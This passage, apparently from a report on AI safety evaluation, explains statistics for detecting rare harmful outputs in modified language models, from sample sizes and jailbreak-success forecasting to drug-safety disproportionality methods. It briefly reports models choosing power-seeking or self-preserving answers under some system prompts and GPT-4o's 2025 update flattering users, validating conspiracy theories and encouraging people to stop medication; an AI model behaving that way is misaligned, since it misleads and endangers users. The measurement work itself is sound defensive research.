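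Here z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, so the first factor is 6.18. The bracketed term measures the random variation in the two observed rates.

For a rise from 1% to 3%, the bracket is 0.0099 + 0.0291 = 0.039, and the squared difference is 0.0004. The formula gives 6.18 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 600 prompts per model. An exact test needs about 700, because the normal approximation underestimates the required number when counts are this low.

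| Original rate | Modified rate | Prompts per model | Expected harmful responses, original and modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 600 | 6 and 18 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,800 | 18 and 36 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 18,500 | 18.5 and 37 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 185,000 | 18.5 and 37 |

The last column shows that a tester needs about 18 harmful responses from the original model and 37 from the modified one to detect a doubling, whatever the rate. The rarer the harm, the more prompts it takes to collect that many.

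In the invented example, 500 prompts per category gave 73% power to detect a rise from 1% to 3%. At 80% power, the smallest detectable rise is about 2.3 points. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% in each of the 2,000 pairs, the auditor would need 37 million responses from the modified models instead of one million. These figures assume a single comparison at the 5% level. Correcting for many comparisons lowers power further. *Adverse effects* (Evans, 2011) warns that in drug trials the usual correction may make the chance of missing a harm unacceptably high.

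Because all 200 modifications share one original model, the auditor can gain some power by running more prompts on the original alone. If it answered 5,000 prompts per category instead of 500, the test would need only 45,000 more responses. With a separate number of prompts for each model, the formula above then gives a power of about 82% instead of 73%. An exact test would do somewhat better. The extra responses would also make the false flags cluster less.

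### What pairing saves

Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number needed. Some requests are much more likely than others to get a harmful response from any version of a model, and in a paired comparison this variation largely cancels. The formula becomes

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (churn − shift²) / shift²

with shift and churn as in the previous section. Suppose a modification raises the rate from 20% to 22%, with churn of 10%, so that 6% of prompts go from harmless to harmful and 4% go the other way. The paired test (McNemar's, described above) needs about 6.18 × 0.0996 / 0.0004, or 1,500 prompts. Without pairing, each model would need about 5,100.

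Pairing saves more prompts when churn is lower. If the two models' labels were unrelated, churn in this example would be 33%, and pairing would save nothing. For the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B in Kaya's quantization study, unrelated labels would also have given 33% churn. The actual churn was 18%, so pairing roughly halved the number of prompts needed.

Pairing helps less when the harm is rare, because most prompts get harmless responses from both models, which leaves little shared variation for pairing to remove. If the harm rate rises from 1% to 3%, at least 2% of labels change, and only 3.9% would change if the two models' labels were unrelated. The tester needs about 600 prompts without pairing. With pairing, that falls to about 300 in the best case, where 2% of labels change, and to about 460 if 3% change.

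*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) is one of the few AI studies that report how large a difference they could have detected. It tested whether 15 AI agents disclosed private information while doing everyday tasks, such as sending a colleague a shopping list. Each agent handled the same 117 scenarios. The paper reports a minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference a test can find with a stated power, of 11.7 percentage points at 80% power and 14.8 points at 95%. For the smallest group of scenarios, with only 18, the published figure was 26 points, so the paper treats comparisons between groups as descriptive. When follow-up experiments with few runs found no significant difference, it reports no detectable difference rather than claiming that the conditions were equivalent.

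Publishing a minimum detectable effect, such as their 11.7 points, lets readers check it. The agents faced the same scenarios, so the paired formula applies, and it gives roughly 11.7 points if about a fifth of the labels differ between two agents. The figure also matches the formula for comparing one group of 117 with a known rate of 65%. It would probably be too optimistic for two independent groups of 117, which would give about 16 points.

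### New prompts or more samples of the same prompt

A tester with a budget of 500 responses could send 500 prompts once each or ten prompts fifty times each, but the two are not equivalent. The previous section described a model A that always responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and never to the rest. If the tester draws ten prompts at random and samples each fifty times, there is a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of the 500 responses is harmful. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.6%, below the true rate of 1%, because it treats the 500 responses as independent when they come from only ten independently drawn prompts.

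For model B, which responds harmfully to every prompt 1% of the time, fifty samples of one prompt are as informative as fifty prompts. Real models fall somewhere between A and B. Where they fall depends on ρ, the correlation between the labels of two responses to the same prompt, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. With K prompts and m samples of each,

effective sample size = K × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

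This is the number of single responses to fresh prompts that would estimate the harmful response rate equally well. This number can't exceed K / ρ, however large m becomes.

ρ can vary widely in jailbreak data. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, repeated three kinds of attack many times on each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Their fitted distributions imply a ρ of about 0.06 for random misspellings used against Llama-3.1-8B, and about 0.63 for machine-written suffixes used against GPT-4.1-mini. With a hundred attempts per request, or 15,900 responses in total, the effective sample size would be about 2,400 in the first case and about 250 in the second.

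Sampling more responses per prompt is still useful in two situations. The first is a paired comparison of models whose responses are sampled randomly, because averaging several responses to each prompt removes much of the disagreement that Kaya found between two runs of the same model. The second is a study of attackers who try repeatedly, because the tester needs to know how the chance of a harmful response varies from prompt to prompt.

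### The rotavirus vaccines

In drug safety, one well-documented harm was too rare to detect in the trials that looked for it. RotaShield, licensed in August 1998, was the first vaccine on the US market against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports that before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 controls developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. The difference was not significant. More than two thirds of the infants had received the vaccine, so chance alone would put at least five of six cases in that group 39% of the time.

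The vaccine's label listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and health officials watched for it. By July 1999 they had 15 reports among vaccinated infants. CDC estimated that 1.5 million doses had been given and, based on the usual rate of the illness, expected 14 to 16 cases by chance in the week after vaccination. Eleven of the reported cases were in infants vaccinated before June and had begun within that week. The count was therefore no higher than expected, but doctors report only some of the cases they see.

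Two early studies, in California and Minnesota, suggested a higher risk, but neither had enough power to establish a difference. Among infants in a Californian health plan, the age-adjusted rate in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, with a confidence interval of 0.7 to 50. CDC still recommended postponing vaccination, because the three sources of data agreed and the next rotavirus season was months away.

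A national study then found that the odds of intussusception were about 22 times as high 3 to 14 days after the first dose (interval 9.6 to 48.9), according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016). The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* puts the excess at one or two cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. At that rate, the trials before approval would have contained only one or two extra cases.

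The FDA required much larger trials for the next two vaccines. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, describe how Merck planned the trial of one of them, RotaTeq, around this single rare event. The planners assumed 50 cases per 100,000 infants per year without the vaccine. Each infant would contribute about 102 days in which a case would count, so 60,000 infants would be expected to have

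60,000 × 50 / 100,000 × 102 / 365 ≈ 8 cases

If the vaccine had no effect and the two groups were equal in size, each case would be equally likely to come from either group, like the changed labels in McNemar's test. If the vaccine multiplied the risk by ten, about ten of every eleven cases would come from the vaccinated group. For the trial to succeed, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the relative risk had to be 10 or below. With eight cases, that meant no more than four could be in the vaccinated group.

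A safety board also learned which group each confirmed case belonged to as soon as it came in. The board could recommend stopping if the number of cases in the vaccine group became significantly too high at any point. The planners simulated the design 10,000 times for each level of risk. A harmless vaccine had a 94% chance of success and a 6% chance of a false stop. A vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk had an 85% to 91% chance of crossing a stopping boundary, depending on which CDC study supplied the pattern.

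Merck planned to enroll 60,000 infants and add groups of 10,000 if needed. The first 60,000 did not meet the criterion, so the company enrolled another group. A trial with a fixed size would have needed about 85,000. Merck's trial ran for four years at more than 500 sites in 11 countries, and staff followed more than 99.9% of the infants. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports that, within 42 days of a dose, there were 6 cases among 34,035 vaccinated infants and 5 among 34,003 given a placebo. The relative risk, adjusted for the trial's design, was 1.6, with an interval from 0.4 to 6.4. *Safety and Efficacy of an Attenuated Vaccine against Severe Rotavirus Gastroenteritis* (2006) reports 6 cases after vaccination and 7 after placebo among 63,225 infants in the trial of the other vaccine, Rotarix.

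These results ruled out a risk as large as RotaShield's but not a smaller one, which surveillance after approval found. Yen and colleagues estimated about 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants in the populations where the risk appeared. In Australia, intussusception was 7 to 10 times as common in the week after the first dose as at other times, depending on the vaccine. This amounted to 5.6 extra cases per 100,000 infants. In Mexico, Rotarix caused up to 3.7 extra cases per 100,000, mostly after the first dose, while in Brazil researchers found an increase only after the second. Early US studies of RotaTeq found no increase, but later ones with more data found roughly one extra case per 100,000.

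An excess of 1 to 6 per 100,000 would have added between a third of a case and two cases to RotaTeq's vaccinated group. By the sample size formula above, a trial with the same follow-up would need roughly 800,000 infants in each group to detect an excess of 5 per 100,000. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* pooled trials covering only 200,594 infants and again found no significant association. If half of those infants received a vaccine, an excess of 1 to 6 per 100,000 would account for only about one to six of the 108 cases, so the result is weak evidence against a risk of this size.

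Surveillance succeeded partly because it started with children who had already had the illness. A self-controlled case series compares how often the illness began shortly after vaccination with how often it began at other times. *Risk of intussusception after monovalent rotavirus vaccine (Rotavac) in Indian infants* calculated that 220 cases would give 80% power to detect a 1.75-fold increase in risk in the week after a dose.

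Regulators kept both vaccines because a small risk can be weighed against a benefit. Yen and colleagues estimate that vaccinating one year's births in Mexico prevents about 11,600 hospital stays and 663 deaths from rotavirus by age five, and causes 41 hospital stays and two deaths from intussusception. Like Merck after its trial, a model tester who finds no significant regression can rule out an increase of the size the test was built to detect, but smaller increases remain possible.

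### Forecasting harms too rare to observe

A tester can measure how likely a model is to respond harmfully to a particular prompt, whereas a vaccine trial shows only whether each infant develops the illness. The tester can sample many responses or, with access to the probabilities the model assigns to words, calculate the chance of a specific harmful reply, even if that chance is one in a million.

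*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. It uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of prompts. The method converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plots the score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the top end of this plot is close to a straight line. The method therefore fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to make the forecast.

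On such a line, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. As powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −4 and −3, a ratio of 0.75. Multiplying −3 by 0.75 gives −2.25 for the top prompt in 10,000, and multiplying again gives about −1.7 for the top prompt in 100,000, which is a probability of 2%. The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts with the highest probabilities. If the second value were 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 6%.

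Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence, which was usually tiny. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses and checked them for a key term, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

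They also applied the method to system prompts, which are one way of modifying a model. They wrote 100,000 system prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and measured how often each led the model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. When no system prompt in the small test raised the probability of such an answer above 50%, their forecasts of the highest probability in the larger set were off by an average of 14 percentage points. A developer could use such a forecast to judge whether any of thousands of planned system prompts is likely to cause harmful behavior, though answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict what a model does in open-ended use.

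The method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. It would fail if attackers changed their approach after seeing the model's refusals, or if users brought the model new kinds of work. It also assumes that the ten highest scores already belong to the straight part of the tail. If a rare phrase switches off a model's refusals and no test prompt contains it, the tail of the test scores won't reflect it. The longest forecasts covered sets about a thousand times as large as the test, far smaller than the billions of queries a popular model receives.

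A forecast that is often wrong by a factor of ten can't show that a modification has doubled a risk. Jones and colleagues did test one kind of comparison, between two models that write attacks. The forecasts picked the better choice for a given budget 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

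Feng and colleagues forecast something different, the share of harmful requests that an attacker can break with many attempts at each. Their method, SABER, assumes that the chance of success on a single attempt varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging the chance of N failures in a row over this distribution gives, for large N,

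success rate after N attempts ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

where C depends on α and β. The preferred version avoids C by starting from the observed success rate after n attempts:

success rate after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − success rate after n attempts) × (n / N)^α

If an attacker has broken 60% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.5, the forecast is that 87% will be broken within 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.5). The remaining 13% are the requests with the lowest chances of success, and α describes how common such requests are.

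The researchers tested the method on all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges, making 10,000 attempts at each of the 159 requests. From samples of 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A baseline that assumed each request's true rate equaled its observed rate had an average error of 12.04 points, mostly because its predictions were too low. It treated a request with no success in 100 attempts as unbreakable, but by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 3%. Even at a rate of 0.1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed.

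The beta assumption passed a statistical check in nine of the 12 combinations, but with only 159 requests such a check can miss moderate departures. A beta distribution also assumes that every request can eventually succeed, so the forecast always approaches 100% as N grows. If a filter blocks 20% of requests every time, the true rate levels off at 80%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that adds a share of unbreakable requests, but a tester would have to estimate that share, and 100 failures do not distinguish an unbreakable request from one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. When SABER erred in their tests, it more often underestimated the risk.

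None of these tests involved a rare harm. In all 12 combinations, at least 72% of requests were broken within 1,000 attempts, and the fitted success rate on a single attempt was at least about 3%. The true values came from the same automated judges as the forecasts, so the small error shows that SABER predicts a judge's labels well, including any mistakes that accumulate over repeated attempts.

SABER also needs more than one attempt per request to estimate how much the success rate varies between requests, because single attempts show only the average. In a simulation with a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. The auditor in the invented example collected only one response per prompt, so they would have to sample the same prompts again before making such a forecast.

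## Disproportionality analysis and what it can and cannot show about models

The sample sizes and forecasts above all start from a known number of prompts. Drug regulators have no equivalent number when they screen reports of side effects, so they compare shares of reports, a method called disproportionality analysis. If liver failure makes up 2% of the reports about one drug and 0.4% of the reports about all others, that drug deserves a closer look, however many people take it. Disproportionality is the number of reports that mention both a drug and an event, divided by the number expected if the two were unrelated.

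User complaints about a deployed model leave the same gap in the data, because nobody outside the company knows how many conversations took place. Disproportionality ratios can miss a dangerous modification and flag a safe one when applied to benchmark results, even though a table of those results by modification and harm category looks like a regulator's table of drugs and events.

### Comparing shares of reports

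For each pair of drug and event, the analyst sorts every report in the database into four groups.

| | Event Y | All other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a | b | a + b |
| All other drugs | c | d | c + d |

The proportional reporting ratio is

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

In a hypothetical database of 100,000 reports, drug X appears in 500, and 10 of those describe liver failure. Of the 99,500 reports on other drugs, 398 describe liver failure. Liver failure therefore appears in 2% of the reports on drug X and 0.4% of the rest, a ratio of 5.

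If M people take drug X and doctors report a fraction f of everything that goes wrong, both a and a + b are proportional to M × f, so M and f cancel in the ratio a / (a + b). When twice as many people take the drug, reports of every event double and the ratio stays the same, but it would also stay the same if the drug became twice as harmful in every respect.

The reporting odds ratio compares the odds of the event rather than its share:

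ROR = (a / b) / (c / d)

The reporting odds ratio in the example is 5.1, close to the proportional reporting ratio because the event makes up a small share of reports. Doctors may report liver failure more readily than a headache, but that tendency cancels out of the odds ratio if it is the same for every drug. To get a 95% confidence interval, the analyst divides and multiplies the odds ratio by exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)), which here gives 2.7 to 9.6.

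*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual thresholds. One common rule flags a pair if its PRR is at least 2, its chi-squared statistic is at least 4 and it has at least 3 reports. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the four counts are from those expected if drug and event were unrelated, and values above 3.84 correspond to a p-value below 0.05. In the example it is about 27.5 with the standard correction for small samples, so the rule flags the pair. Another common rule requires at least 3 reports and a confidence interval entirely above 1.

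After the analysis flags a drug and an event, specialists read the individual reports and check whether the drug's label already mentions the event. The ratio of 5 does not mean that drug X makes liver failure five times as likely. According to Cutroneo and colleagues, studies that compared reporting ratios with measured relative risks found only weak to moderate correlations, and only for some kinds of reaction.

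### Shrinking ratios that rest on few reports

Both ratios become unstable when reports are few, which produces many false flags for very rare events, as Suling and Pigeot (2012), in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, explain. The reason is easiest to see from the expected count, which is the number of reports a pair would have if drug and event were unrelated:

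E = (reports about the drug × reports of the event) / all reports

Suppose a drug appears in 100 of a million reports, and an event also appears in 100. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of reports with both is 0.01, so a single such report is 100 times the expected count. In a database with 100,000 such pairs, about 1,000 would have a report by chance. *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) analyzes FDA data covering 1,398 drugs and 952 events, or 1.3 million pairs. The counts total 4.9 million, but most pairs have a count of 0 or 1.

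Requiring at least three reports removes the worst of these coincidences but treats a ratio based on three reports like one based on three hundred. Shrinkage is more gradual. It pulls each ratio towards a common value, usually 1, and pulls hardest where there is least data. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which analyzes the World Health Organization's reports, uses a measure called the information component. In the version that R Documentation's *Information component* describes, with O for the observed count,

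IC = log₂((O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5))

An IC of 0 means that the pair appears as often as expected, and an IC of 1 means twice as often. Adding a half to both counts makes little difference when they are large. With 20 reports against an expected 5, the ratio inside the logarithm falls only from 4 to 3.7, but with one report against an expected 0.01, it falls from 100 to 2.9. The 95% interval around the estimate comes from a gamma distribution, which is defined over positive numbers, with parameters O + 0.5 and E + 0.5. With one or two reports, the lower end of the interval stays below a ratio of 1 however small the expected count is, so the pair cannot be flagged.

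The half in that formula is a convention. The statistician William DuMouchel proposed estimating the amount of shrinkage from the database itself. DuMouchel's 1999 model assumes that a pair's count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare, independent events, with mean λ × E. Here λ is the pair's underlying reporting ratio, which the analyst wants to estimate. Across the database, λ varies according to a mixture of two gamma distributions:

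λ ~ w × Gamma(α₁, β₁) + (1 − w) × Gamma(α₂, β₂)

One part of the mixture can describe the many pairs with ratios around 1 or lower, and the other can describe the few with much higher ratios. The software fits the five parameters to the counts in the whole table. This makes it an empirical Bayes method, because the data determine the prior distribution, which describes how λ varies before the analyst looks at any particular pair.

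The model then updates that prior for each pair. Within each part of the mixture, a count of n changes α to α + n and β to β + E, so the mean moves from α / β to (α + n) / (β + E). (The information component's estimate is the special case of a single gamma distribution with α = β = 0.5.) The count also changes the probability that the pair belongs to the high-ratio part. The score, called the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), is the geometric mean of the updated distribution for λ. EB05 is that distribution's fifth percentile, so under the model λ exceeds it with 95% probability.

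Suppose, for illustration, that the ratios for 95% of pairs come from a gamma distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other 5% from one with a mean and standard deviation of 5. One report where 0.01 were expected raises the probability that the pair belongs to the high-ratio group from 5% to 19%. Twenty reports where 5 were expected raise it to 63%. The table gives the scores under this prior.

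| Reports | Expected | Plain ratio | Shrunk ratio from the IC, with 95% interval | EBGM | EB05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 (0.2 to 9.2) | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 3.7 (2.3 to 5.5) | 3.4 | 2.1 |

Both methods reverse the order of the two pairs. A common rule flags pairs with an EB05 of at least 2. Here, only the pair with 20 reports meets that threshold. Szarfman, Machado and O'Neill (2002), in *Use of Screening Algorithms and Computer Systems to Efficiently Signal Higher-Than-Expected Combinations*, applied this rule to the 1.2 million drug-event pairs that had at least one report in the FDA's database. It flagged 3.4% of them, or about 41,000, which is far too many to investigate in depth.

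Shrinkage can also hide a real side effect. A drug that makes a very rare event 100 times more likely at first produces the same data as a coincidence, and both scores stay low until more reports arrive. In the FDA's data, pairs began to reach an EBGM above 5 at a plain ratio of about 10,000 with two reports, 100 with ten, and 10 with twenty.

*A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) describes later methods with more flexible priors. These can allow for pairs that cannot occur, such as a tablet and a reaction at an injection site. The review also argues that analysts should estimate how strong an association is and how uncertain that estimate is, instead of only sorting pairs into flagged and unflagged. Two pairs might both have an estimated ratio of 1.5, one with an interval from 1.05 to 4.95 and the other from 1.45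 to 1.65. Both would receive a flag, but the second estimate is much more precise.

### What the FDA found this way

The first vaccine signal that the FDA detected with the gamma-Poisson method alone was for febrile seizures (convulsions during a fever) in young children who had received Fluzone, an influenza vaccine, in the 2010–11 season. The analysts had fixed in advance the threshold, the adjustments and the part of the database to use, so they could not have tuned these choices to produce the signal.

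Another success involved two drugs for Graves' disease, which makes the thyroid overactive. Doctors had used propylthiouracil and methimazole interchangeably in children for more than 60 years. Among patients aged 17 or younger, propylthiouracil had high scores for several kinds of severe liver injury and methimazole did not. The FDA's scientists had expected the result for propylthiouracil but were surprised that methimazole looked safer. Doctors came to reserve propylthiouracil for women who need treatment in the first trimester of pregnancy. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against comparing drugs by their reporting ratios, since patients and reporting habits differ from drug to drug. This comparison was more defensible because the two drugs treated the same disease in the same age group.

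Disproportionality analysis might also have given an earlier warning about a faulty heart device. Looking back at its device reports, the FDA found that data mining could have detected in March 2006 that wires in an implanted defibrillator were fracturing, ten months before traditional methods did. But the analysts had the advantage of already knowing which fault to look for.

The FDA selected these cases as successes, so they do not show how often a flag is correct. Loke and colleagues searched for later confirmation of 56 published signals and found none, a much less favorable result, although a lack of follow-up studies does not prove a signal false.

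### How reporting distorts the ratios

Reporting ratios are most reliable when people report all drugs in roughly the same way. In *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of uneven reporting. They searched 20.7 million FDA reports for drugs that might cause osteonecrosis (the death of bone that has lost its blood supply) outside the jaw. Forty-seven drugs met all four of their statistical criteria, but many of those flags turned out to have other explanations.

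Masking occurs when one drug produces so many reports of an event that it raises the expected count for every other drug. In the liver failure example above, suppose another drug known for causing liver failure adds 1,600 reports of it. Liver failure then makes up about 2% of reports for drugs other than X, and the ratio for drug X falls from 5 to 1. Qi and colleagues checked for this effect with 34 negative controls, drugs with no plausible way of causing osteonecrosis. All 34 had a reporting odds ratio below 1, with a median of 0.16, which taken at face value would mean that antihistamines and statins protect against the condition. Removing reports about the drugs responsible for the masking raised the other drugs' ratios by a factor of about 2.35. This may be an extreme case, since *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* notes that serious masking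 is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects events that people rarely report.

Publicity can create a flag or inflate one. Tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug, was the subject of mass lawsuits in the United States over bone and kidney damage. Its reporting odds ratio for osteonecrosis was 157.9 across all reports but 6.3 among reports from health professionals. Lawyers had filed 84.5% of the 7,027 cases. In Japan's database, where lawsuits had much less influence, the ratio was 10.5, and in Canada's it was 6.2, though from only three cases. Removing reports labelled as coming from lawyers was not enough to correct the problem, because law firms also recruit patients who file reports themselves. After that removal, 46 of the 47 flagged drugs still met the criteria, compared with 35 when the analysis used only reports from health professionals.

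A drug can be associated with an event because the disease it treats causes that event, which epidemiologists call confounding by indication. Voxelotor treats sickle-cell disease, which itself damages bone. Its ratio was 5.1 against the whole database but 0.97 among reports about patients with sickle-cell disease. For asparaginase, a leukaemia drug, the ratio fell from 13.3 to 7.1 when the comparison was limited to reports about leukaemia patients, so the disease explains part of the association but probably not all of it.

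Restricting the comparison can introduce a new distortion. Among reports about HIV patients, 94% of the osteonecrosis cases named tenofovir disoproxil or a drug sold in combination with it, so the lawsuit reports masked signals for other drugs. As a result, the HIV drug abacavir had a ratio of 0.10, which would suggest strong protection if the masking were ignored.

### Two modifications that the ratios misjudge

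A benchmark has none of these reporting problems, but it does have denominators, and a reporting ratio ignores them.

In the invented example, the original model gives about 5 harmful responses to 500 prompts in each of 10 harm categories. Suppose one of the auditor's modifications triples the harmful response rate in every category, while another gives 1 harmful response in each of nine categories and still gives 5 in the tenth. When computing the ratios, each modification takes the place of the drug, the harm category takes the place of the event, each harmful response counts as a report, and the original model takes the place of all other drugs.

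| Invented example | Original model | Worse in every category | Better in nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses in each of categories 1 to 9 | 5 | 15 | 1 |
| Harmful responses in category 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Total in 5,000 prompts | 50 | 150 | 14 |
| Category 10's share of the total | 10% | 10% | 36% |
| PRR for category 10 | | 1.0 | 3.6 |

The modification that tripled the rate of every harm has a ratio of 1 in all ten categories, so no threshold flags it. However, a direct comparison of 150 harmful responses in 5,000 with 50 in 5,000 gives a p-value below one in a billion. The modification that became safer in nine categories has a ratio of 3.6 in the tenth, even though its harm rate there did not change.

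The comparison group determines whether that ratio leads to a flag. If the auditor compares the modification with the original model alone, the corrected chi-squared statistic is 3.7, just short of the required 4. A regulator would compare a drug with all others in the database, and the nearest equivalent for the auditor is the other 199 modifications. If those also average 5 harmful responses per category, the ratio is still 3.6, but the chi-squared statistic is 7.6 and the pair meets all three criteria. An auditor who relied on these flags would reject a modification that gives fewer than a third as many harmful responses as the original, and approve one that gives three times as many.

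The error follows from the formula. When both models answer the same number of prompts in each category,

PRR for a category = (rate ratio in that category) / (rate ratio over all categories)

where a rate ratio is the modified model's rate of harmful responses divided by the original's. For the worse modification, this is 3 / 3, or 1. For the better one, it is 1 / 0.28, or 3.6. The reporting ratio therefore describes how a model's harms are distributed across categories and contains no information about their overall level. A drug regulator accepts that loss because the overall level of reports depends so heavily on sales and reporting habits. A model tester gives up the most important result of the test.

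Neither shrinkage nor more data solves the problem. When the auditor compares the better modification with the other 199, the information component's shrunk ratio is 2.9, and the lower end of its interval is almost exactly 1. This result is borderline only because the counts are small. With 5,000 prompts per category and the same rates, the modification would give 50 of its 140 harmful responses in category 10, and the usual thresholds would clearly flag it.

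Masking also happens much more easily with only ten categories than in a database with thousands of events. Suppose a modification in the invented example raises one category from 5 harmful responses to 100, raises a second from 5 to 10, and leaves the other eight at 5. The second category makes up 10 of 150 harmful responses, compared with 5 of 50 for the original, so its ratio is 0.67, which suggests an improvement even though its rate of harmful responses has doubled.

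A poor comparison group can hide a regression too. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug that damages the heart, which can go unflagged when analysts compare it only with other cancer drugs, because many of those also damage the heart. Similarly, if most of an auditor's modifications made a model more willing to help with cyberattacks, the higher rate would look normal when the modified models were compared only with each other. Comparing each modified model with the original avoids this.

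### Where the ratios remain useful

A tester who has counted the prompts should compare the rates directly, first over all categories and then in each one. A reporting ratio can then help identify the harm that a modification affects most. In the invented example, if a modification raised one category from 5 harmful responses to 15 and left the rest at 5, the ratio would be (15 / 60) / (5 / 50), or 2.5, in that category and 0.83 in each of the others. The ratio adds little when the direct rates are reliable, because they already show that one category tripled.

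Disproportionality analysis adds more when the judge misses a larger share of one model's harmful responses than of the other's. Suppose that a judge catches 90% of the original's harmful responses but only 60% of the modified model's, and never mislabels a harmless one. On average it would count 45 of the original's 50 harmful responses and 36 of the modified model's 60, so the modified model would look safer. The ratio for the affected category would still be (9 / 36) / (4.5 / 45), or 2.5, because the judge's omissions cancel in the same way as a doctor's unreported cases. This requires the judge to miss the same share of a model's harmful responses in every category. False positives do not cancel, and at rates near 1% they can outnumber the true harmful responses.

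Complaints from users are much closer to the data these methods were built for. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained on social media that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) use this case to argue for permanent systems that would collect reports about a particular AI system and analyze them together. Their proposal draws partly on the US system for reporting vaccine reactions, and they knew of no mainstream mechanism of this kind for AI.

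A reporting ratio would suit a system like that. Suppose it received 2,000 reports about a new version of a model, 200 of them about excessive flattery, and 30,000 reports about earlier versions, 300 of them about excessive flattery. Flattery accounts for 10% of the reports about the new version and 1% of those about earlier versions, so the ratio is 10. An outside researcher could calculate this without knowing how many conversations each version had. The company would know that number, but not what share of users with a bad experience had reported it.

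Reports about models would probably have the same distortions as drug reports. Dai and colleagues point out that social media favors failures that make entertaining posts, and some users deliberately provoked GPT-4o's flattery to share the results. After such publicity, the proportion of reports about flattery can rise even if the model has not changed. Confounding by indication would arise because people choose different models for different purposes. A companion chatbot would receive more reports about self-harm than a coding assistant, even if both responded equally well to users in distress. Analysts could limit these problems as Qi and colleagues did, by comparing reports about the same kind of use and checking whether a flag still appears in reports from people with less reason to join a campaign.

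A version that became worse in every respect would still have ratios near 1. It would generate more reports, but so would an increase in the number of users or in their willingness to complain. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate exposure, the number of opportunities for harm, separately from harm. If harm grows faster than exposure, the rate of harm per use is rising. Where public data cannot support even a rough estimate, they ask experts for a plausible range, and they leave the question unclassified only if the experts cannot agree or the range spans more than a factor of 100. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) also uses proxies for exposure, and adds Google search trends to separate changes in risk from changes in public attention.

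Neither of these approaches is a disproportionality analysis, and no published study appears to have applied one to AI incidents or to user reports about language models. Mengesha and colleagues found no agreement on how to analyze AI incident data. They also note that the EU's AI Act requires certain companies to report serious incidents to authorities, but does not require the authorities to combine or publish those reports.

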